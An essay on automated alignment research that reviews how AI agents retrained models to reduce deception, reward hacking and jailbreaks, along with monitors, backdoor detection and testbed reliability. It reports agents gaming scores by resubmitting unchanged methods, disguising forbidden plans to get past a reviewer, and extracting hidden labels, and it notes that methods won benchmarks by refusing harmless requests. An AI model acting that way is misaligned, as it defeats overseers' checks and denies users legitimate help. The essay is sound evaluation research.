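In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to retrain small open models to reduce alignment failures the models already had. For each of ten failures, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. With each method, the agents could train the model for about half an hour on one processor. They could not train it on benchmark questions or train it to imitate a stronger model.

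Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For benchmark $b$, the share of the gap closed is

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b},$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect score. A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares:

$$(c_1\times c_2\times\cdots\times c_n)^{1/n}.$$

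A method that closes 60% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 60%. One that closes 90%, 90% and 0% has the same ordinary average but scores 0, because the score is a geometric mean. The geometric mean rewards methods that improve results on every benchmark. The target is a perfect score because, without a reference model, nobody knows how these models would have scored if they had never developed the fault.

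The team also used file permissions to hide one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The table lists the best score Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported for each failure and how the hidden benchmark differed from the ones the agents worked on.

| Failure | Methods proposed | Gap closed by the winner | New material in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
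| Deception | 163 | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% | Another family of disguises |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Scenes with two people |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | Another privacy law |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | Unseen games from the same collection |
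| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | Repeated pushback from the user |

Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method's objective, data and settings, and why it expected the method to work. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed materially. Nobody could change the paper after seeing the results, so an agent couldn't invent a new rationale to fit them.

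No one can score these frozen descriptions as forecasts, because the rules barred agents from claiming an outcome. In one description of a method to reduce sycophancy, the agent wrote that it expected the training to work on unseen questions, but it gave no effect size or probability.

### Results beyond the optimized benchmarks

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had done nothing and each comparison were a coin toss, all ten would show an improvement about one time in 1,000. This is good evidence that the methods had some effect.

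For each failure, the team then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it in two more ways. The gains remained on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, although the largest of these had only 14 billion weights. The other test was a Petri audit, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, conversed with the model for one, three or five turns and rated its worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The chosen methods improved the ratings for almost every failure and conversation length. The audit is the cleanest of the tests because its results played no part in choosing the methods.

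A large gain on the benchmarks doesn't guarantee a large gain in the audit. The winning method for deception closed 82% of the benchmark gap, but its audit rating fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, 28% of the way to a perfect 1. The winning method for prompt injection closed 79% of the benchmark gap, and its audit rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way. The scales measure different things, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who saw only the benchmarks would have thought the two methods about equally good.

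In a separate trial, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent's best method closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

The agent needed about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic estimates is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, though that procedure has to deal with far more than ten failures. The audit both guided the search and supplied the final score here, so it was no longer an independent test.

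### The best of 150 attempts

For nine of the ten failures in the August study, the winner had the highest score among more than 150 proposed methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score has random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The highest score will then be about $2.6\sigma$ above the true value on average. If every method really closes 50% of the gap and $\sigma$ is 5 points, the winner will appear to close about 63%. The exaggeration is smaller when some methods are better than others, because the winner then depends partly on quality.

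Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias. It affects the sizes in the table but can't explain the gains on the hidden benchmarks, which the leaderboard did not take into account. The team also audited methods from different parts of two leaderboards, with these average ratings:

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
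| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audit came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. Above the middle, higher benchmark scores brought little or no further improvement. The team suggests that there may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that such small models may have been close to their limit, or that audit results may still have been improving, but too slowly to detect with only four methods. Lucky scores near the top of the leaderboard would also produce this pattern.

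A monitor searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. One of the repeat submissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

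Optimizing for a single benchmark was a bigger problem than relying on a lucky score. When a team of agents worked on only one test of prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test and 2.0% on a second, but widened the gap on a third by 11.9%. Three larger teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark and improved their scores on it, but on three benchmarks they hadn't seen, their winning methods changed scores by close to zero on average.

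Refusing more requests is an easy way to do well on such a benchmark. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the methods that closed most of the gap often did so by refusing more. Methods that the team rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those it accepted. Across the HarmBench and StrongREJECT runs, compliance with harmless requests fell as low as 6%, well below the team's required minimum of 58%.

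### Comparisons with human researchers

The August study also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The people could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents could learn from every result. This was a severe handicap because the overall score was a geometric mean, so an idea that did not improve one of the benchmarks scored zero, and its author could not find out which benchmark it was and revise the idea. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the checks on general abilities and scored above zero. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they do not treat this as a direct comparison between the people and the agents.

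A chart in Anthropic's summary makes the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it was. For deception, it shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six people's proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

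The April comparison was fairer because the two researchers had a week to improve their results. But they were tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and spent 800 hours in total. A better test would give people the same feedback and number of attempts as the agents, or compare people's proposals with the agents' first attempts.

### One study, two titles

The August study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's research blog. The preprint's title drops "Reliably" and describes the failures as "Well-characterized". Both versions report the same main results, so the changes affect only what the team claims based on those results.

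"Well-characterized" is the more important change. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, which gave the agents something to optimize, so the study doesn't show what agents could do about a failure that nobody has learned to measure. The preprint still uses "reliably" to describe the agents' ability to raise their benchmark scores.

The preprint also makes smaller changes, such as describing the human proposals as "one-shot". It replaces the blog's contrast between an objective benchmark and a fallible human with a reference to evaluations chosen in advance. This wording is more accurate because language models grade some of the benchmarks and can make mistakes too.

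The versions also differ on side effects. The abstract of a PDF with the blog's title claims that the methods work "while preserving general capability", while the preprint says "largely preserving". The weaker wording is right because the team's checks could miss a loss of capability. The team tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions, and rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass even if a score fell by up to about 11 points.

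The reported methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop alone is small enough to be chance, but chance is very unlikely to produce drops in all ten. Anthropic nevertheless claims in its summary that the agents found fixes for all ten "without degrading capabilities".

### What kind of claim each result supports

The PGR of 0.97 shows that a method can reach that score on that test. It isn't a claim about detecting, removing or ruling out a property, and nobody predicted it. The other main results fit the four kinds of claim, though each lacks something a stronger version would need.

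| Result | Kind of claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat methods also work on maths, coding or Claude Sonnet 4 | Prediction | A stated size; one method failed on coding, and the Sonnet trial showed no clear gain |
| Ten failures became rarer on the benchmarks | Removal, but only in the weak sense of suppression | A reference model and a relearning test |
| The fixes also work on hidden benchmarks, in audits and on larger models | Prediction | A forecast of how large the gains would be |
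| Agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts | Detection | The monitor's recall |
| No reported method involved cheating | Absence | The monitor's recall, and evidence about kinds of cheating it doesn't look for |
| General abilities survived the training | Absence of harm | Larger tests of more abilities; instruction-following probably got worse |

The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the agents' cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. The monitor's recall would be easy to measure by planting cheating in some of the agents' records.

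### Agents scored on planted answers

Researchers have used planted properties to score agents on auditing, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their investigator. An experiment in *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* used planted answers to score an agent on inventing a better research tool.

The task was to improve sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so the researcher used *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of artificial data generated from known features. Overnight, Claude raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95, out of a possible 1. Within another day, with occasional human advice, it reached 0.97, which the researcher had thought impossible for a sparse autoencoder. Part of the improvement came from an algorithm Claude found in a 2010 paper.

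In the discussion under the post, the researcher suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimizing for this one artificial model, and plans to build a set of models with different properties. The benchmark's developers describe it as a lower-bound test, because a tool that fails on data built to suit it is unlikely to work on a real language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there. The researcher knew the structure of artificial data in this case, so the result isn't evidence about whether an agent could remove a habit that somebody had planted in a language model.

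## Which claims of an automated researcher deserve credit?

The agents in the August study usually proposed more than 150 methods for fixing one alignment failure, so a developer who uses such agents needs a policy for deciding which of their claims to believe. A simple policy is to trust an agent's testbed score only as evidence about the kind of claim the testbed can check. If an agent has a good record of finding planted habits, the developer has some reason to trust its findings but no reason yet to trust its forecasts.

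### Credit by kind of claim

An automated researcher's claim that it can detect flaws deserves credit if it holds up in a sealed test that includes both planted flaws and decoys. In a sealed test, the agent never sees the answers or handles the test models directly. The decoys are clean models with harmless oddities. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of backdoor detectors in TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with a planted backdoor, and competing teams could practise on some of these. For the official scores, the teams submitted their detection software, and a government laboratory ran it on withheld models, on machines with no internet connection.

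Submitting software instead of answers prevents entrants from using the score to extract hidden labels. In Anthropic's April study, agents extracted them by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. A TrojAI team could not do this, because it never saw the test models and had no answers to change.

The clean models were essential because false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Detectors often mistook a model's ordinary classification errors for a backdoor. Techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models, so a detection score supports claims only about the type of model tested.

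An agent's claim to have removed a behaviour deserves credit only if somebody named the tests beforehand. Otherwise the agent could try twenty ways of bringing the behaviour back and report only the fifteen that failed. Even then, it deserves credit only for a removal that withstood those tests. Reese and colleagues conclude that the removal methods in TrojAI could reduce the threat from a backdoor, but that defenders could not be certain a treated model was clean.

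A prediction earns credit only if the agent registers it before training and gives a size or probability that a measurement can contradict. An absence claim earns no credit as a whole, though its components can, such as the recall of the audit that found nothing. Concluding from those components that "this model is clean" takes assumptions that no testbed score can justify.

### A worked example

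Suppose a developer asks an automated researcher to remove the flattery planted in Model A. The agent retrains the model and submits a report with four claims: its auditing tool finds hidden habits, its training has removed the flattery, it can predict how such training changes other behaviour, and the retrained model has no harmful hidden habits. All the numbers below are invented.

The developer tests the tool on 40 sealed models, 20 with planted habits and 20 decoys. The tool flags 17 of the models with planted habits and 2 of the decoys.

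Before the agent started, the developer had also named three tests of whether the flattery was removed: requests in five languages, long conversations with needy users, and a relearning test. Across 1,000 replies in the first two tests, the retrained model flatters 3.1% of the time and the reference model 2.6%. In the relearning test, both models get the same brief training on flattering replies, and the rates rise to 31% and 30%. The agent reports that the model passed four more tests, which the agent devised later. Those results deserve no credit yet, because nobody knows how many other tests the agent tried. They could earn credit if the developer names the four tests now and repeats them with new prompts.

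The agent also registered 20 forecasts, and 15 were right. A simple rule, which assumes that every change will match the average of earlier training runs, would have been right 12 times. Finally, the agent ran its tool on the finished model and found nothing.

| Claim | What earns credit | Strength (95% confidence) | What remains opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool finds hidden habits | It finds planted habits of the tested kinds | Moderate: recall of 62–97%, false alarm rate of 1–32% | It would do as well on habits nobody planted |
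| The flattery is gone | The model flatters about as often as the reference model in the three named tests | Good for those tests: at most 2 points more often, or 5 after relearning | No other test would bring it back |
| The agent can predict side effects | 15 of 20 registered forecasts were right | Weak: only three better than the simple rule | The agent understands how the training generalizes |
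| The model has no harmful hidden habits | An audit with the recall above found nothing | No stronger than the first claim | The model is clean |

The first claim is less useful than its recall suggests. If one real model in ten had a hidden habit, only about half of the models the tool flagged would have one. The agent's lead over the simple rule could easily be luck. Even if the two disagreed only three times and the agent was right each time, chance would produce that result one time in eight.

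As for the last claim, if someone starts from a 10% chance of a hidden habit and assumes that real habits are as easy to find as planted ones, they can calculate a remaining chance of about 2%. Neither the 10% nor the assumption comes from the testbed. The developer may still act on the agent's opinion, but should record it as an opinion.

### Errors that reviewers don't notice

Much of alignment research consists of judgements like those in the last column. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn about them in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree about whether the result is good. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't explain how they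 know. But the paper is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

The team considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess the next. Agents and people gather evidence and combine it into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys that model, which then helps assess its successor. The argument assumes that no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

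Researchers can't put a powerful model where it could do serious harm just to see what happens, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in a test, and judge how much that reveals about how it would behave there. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors that people notice, so their remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

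Scientists have usually corrected such errors through further research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but abandoned the idea after new experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because a mistaken assessment may become apparent only after the developer has deployed a dangerous model.

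An assessment can be wrong even when the studies behind it are sound. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which ten studies all suggest a model is safe but rely on the same theory of how models behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that, if the theory is right, each study has an 80% chance of a reassuring result when the model is safe and a 40% chance when it is scheming. If the studies are treated as independent, ten reassuring results lower a 10% chance of scheming to about 1 in 9,200. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model is as likely as a safe one to produce reassuring results. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 90, roughly a hundred times higher than in the first calculation.

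This argument is about what could happen, rather than an assessment that has already gone wrong. The team acknowledges that many errors in agents' research are still fairly easy to catch, but expects them to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to check.

### How far a benchmark can replace a judge

Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply to this argument in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They use benchmarks chosen in advance to decide whether a fix works, so a reviewer's flawed judgement can't lead them to accept a bad one.

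The reply succeeds for the claim that a method improves a score, because a useless method will still score low even if an agent writes a persuasive account of it. However, people chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and someone still has to judge what a better score implies about a deployed model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their evaluations are proxies for misbehaviour in deployment and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

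The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. The August study shows that agents can do well on measurable problems, while the warning is mainly about problems that nobody can measure directly. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives a reason why better benchmarks may not close the gap: tests are often less safe to run the more directly they measure the outcome people care about.

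The reply would be weaker if agents wrote their own benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a flaw in such a benchmark would affect all later research that optimises for it. Under the crediting rule, an agent's score on a test it designed gets no credit until someone has independently checked the test.

### Would the rule favour easy questions?

If only scored claims earn credit, researchers may neglect questions that are hard to score. In the August study, agents searching for a better score tried a narrow range of methods. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of their methods for reducing power seeking trained it to prefer some replies over others. The team attributes this to the published literature, which the agents had read, so the scoring may not be the cause.

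It also found a partial remedy, which was to accept only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. The winning methods under this rule did at least as well on the benchmarks. In separate Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

That remedy widens the choice of methods but not of questions. For questions, the best reply to the objection is that the rule applies only to what a developer believes. The developer can still fund work that nobody can score yet, and some of that work could produce new tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, for example, propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into an evaluation. The objection still has some force, because funding tends to follow credit. A developer could counter this by reserving a fixed share of its computing budget for unscored questions.

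### Does skill at checkable work carry over?

Employers often trust people's work even when they can't check it. A statistician whose results are right whenever someone checks them probably deserves some trust on results nobody can check. The same may be true of agents, and if it is, following the rule means ignoring useful evidence.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a related reason for optimism. He thinks much of alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that automating this part could help greatly with the more conceptual part. But agents could provide that help by testing and improving other research, even if a good experimental record doesn't make an agent's opinions reliable.

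The most direct evidence so far is discouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to produce a paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers reviewed both papers and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

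The agents' main weakness was judgement. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as important findings. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did well in the August study, where it had a score to improve, and badly here, where it had to decide what would count as an answer.

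Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol. But they did not compare many agents, so their study can't show whether agents that are better at checkable work also tend to have better judgement.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a study of training, offers weaker evidence. It compared reinforcement learning that used an automatic checker with training that used a reward model, which can score replies that have no definite right answer. Training on chat prompts with the reward model improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with the checker did. Training with the checker also improved open-ended replies, but those gains soon levelled off, whatever the prompts. The experiments involved single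 replies with no extended reasoning, so they were very different from a research project.

Researchers would have to score the same agents on both kinds of work to settle the matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of fuzzy tasks with known answers: research completed after the agent's training data ends, and work that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. A laboratory could score thirty agents on sealed testbeds, then give each the early notes and results from completed projects and ask which conclusions would hold up.

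If the agents with higher testbed scores also judged the projects better, and this held for new agents, a testbed score would justify some trust in an agent's judgement. The correlation would have to hold among the strongest agents, because one that came only from the gap between very weak and very strong agents would not help a developer decide how far to trust a strong one. Even then, the result might not extend to questions that researchers haven't settled, since these may be harder to judge.

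### Human researchers don't follow the rule either

People regularly earn credit with less than the rule requires. NeurIPS tested its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by giving the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Human researchers also do things that a monitor might flag in an agent. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), the developers of the language model RoBERTa kept the version that scored best on a validation set and reported its score on that same set. The most common form of cheating in the August study was similar. Agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

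The fairest response is to apply the rule to everyone, because a person's claim that a model is clean is also an opinion. In practice, there are still reasons to be stricter with agents. Agents built on the same model share its blind spots, so agreement among ten of them is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who trained in different places. Reviewers also have much more practice at spotting human mistakes. These are differences of degree, since people in the same field share assumptions too.

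### How testbeds wear out

Even a well-made testbed becomes less reliable as agents use it, because each score gives them a little information about the particular test cases. An agent that keeps whatever changes raise its score will keep some that help only on those cases, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. The score will gradually exceed what the method would achieve on new cases.

In ordinary use, agents often overfit the test data only slightly. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) set Claude agents to improve models on eight datasets. When the agents saw only a score for each attempt, their results on the test data stayed close to their results on data they never used. They did just as well when told only whether an attempt had beaten the previous best. But when the researchers gave them the test examples and told them to maximise the score "at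 all costs", the agents' scores were inflated by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Planted testbeds are more fragile because they are smaller. With one-bit feedback, Bertran and colleagues prove a limit on how far a measured accuracy can be from the true one. Let $n$ be the number of test cases, $T$ the number of attempts allowed and $K$ the number of improvements allowed, counting the first attempt as an improvement. If the agent divides the permitted chance of error, $\delta$, equally between the improvements, the margin at improvement $j$ is

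$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_jK/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

$N_j$ counts the different sequences of feedback that could have led to that improvement. With more possible sequences, the agent could have learned more about the test, so the margin is wider. The table applies the formula to 50 attempts and seven improvements at 95% confidence. The first row matches the researchers' smaller datasets, the second a TrojAI round on language models, and the third AuditBench.

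| Independent test cases | Margin at the first attempt | Margin at the seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 136 | 14 points | 28 points |
| 56 | 22 points | 44 points |

These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error is usually smaller. But after seven improvements on 56 models, a measured accuracy of 90% would guarantee only that the true accuracy is above 46%. The guarantee would be even weaker for AuditBench, because its models share 14 behaviours.

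Detailed feedback can make a reused test unreliable sooner. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) deliberately attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of submissions. When the attacker saw a separate result for each task, it ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials on average. When it saw the overall score only if that score set a new record, this happened in 49%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. It could affect automated researchers, though, because the August agents saw a separate result for every benchmark they were optimising.

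A developer can make a testbed last longer by limiting submissions and revealing less about each one. TrojAI made teams wait between submissions. Feedback can also be limited to one bit, which did not hurt the agents' performance in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues.

The same researchers also found a way to check for wear afterwards. They gave a new agent a short description of the winning method, but no access to the test, and asked it to reproduce the result. The agent failed to reproduce all 38 of the inflated results, but only 6 of the other 64. The check would be less reliable on a planted testbed, because even a short description can contain the answers. An agent told to "look for flattery, submarines and Italian food" would reproduce the result perfectly, although that advice would help only with a testbed that contained those quirks.

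Newly planted models avoid this problem, provided that the planted properties are new too. The builders should also vary how they plant the properties, or an agent may learn to recognise the traces of a single method. TrojAI prepared new models for each round of its competition, which took a lot of computing time. Even its simpler image models each took 5 to 10 hours to train on a powerful processor, so a test set of 144 would take 720 to 1,440 hours.

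Developers can save work by letting agents practise on old plants and keeping a small new set hidden for the final claim. The developer scores each agent on that set once and withholds the result until the agent has finished its work. Afterwards, the developer can release the set for practice and replace it with another hidden one.
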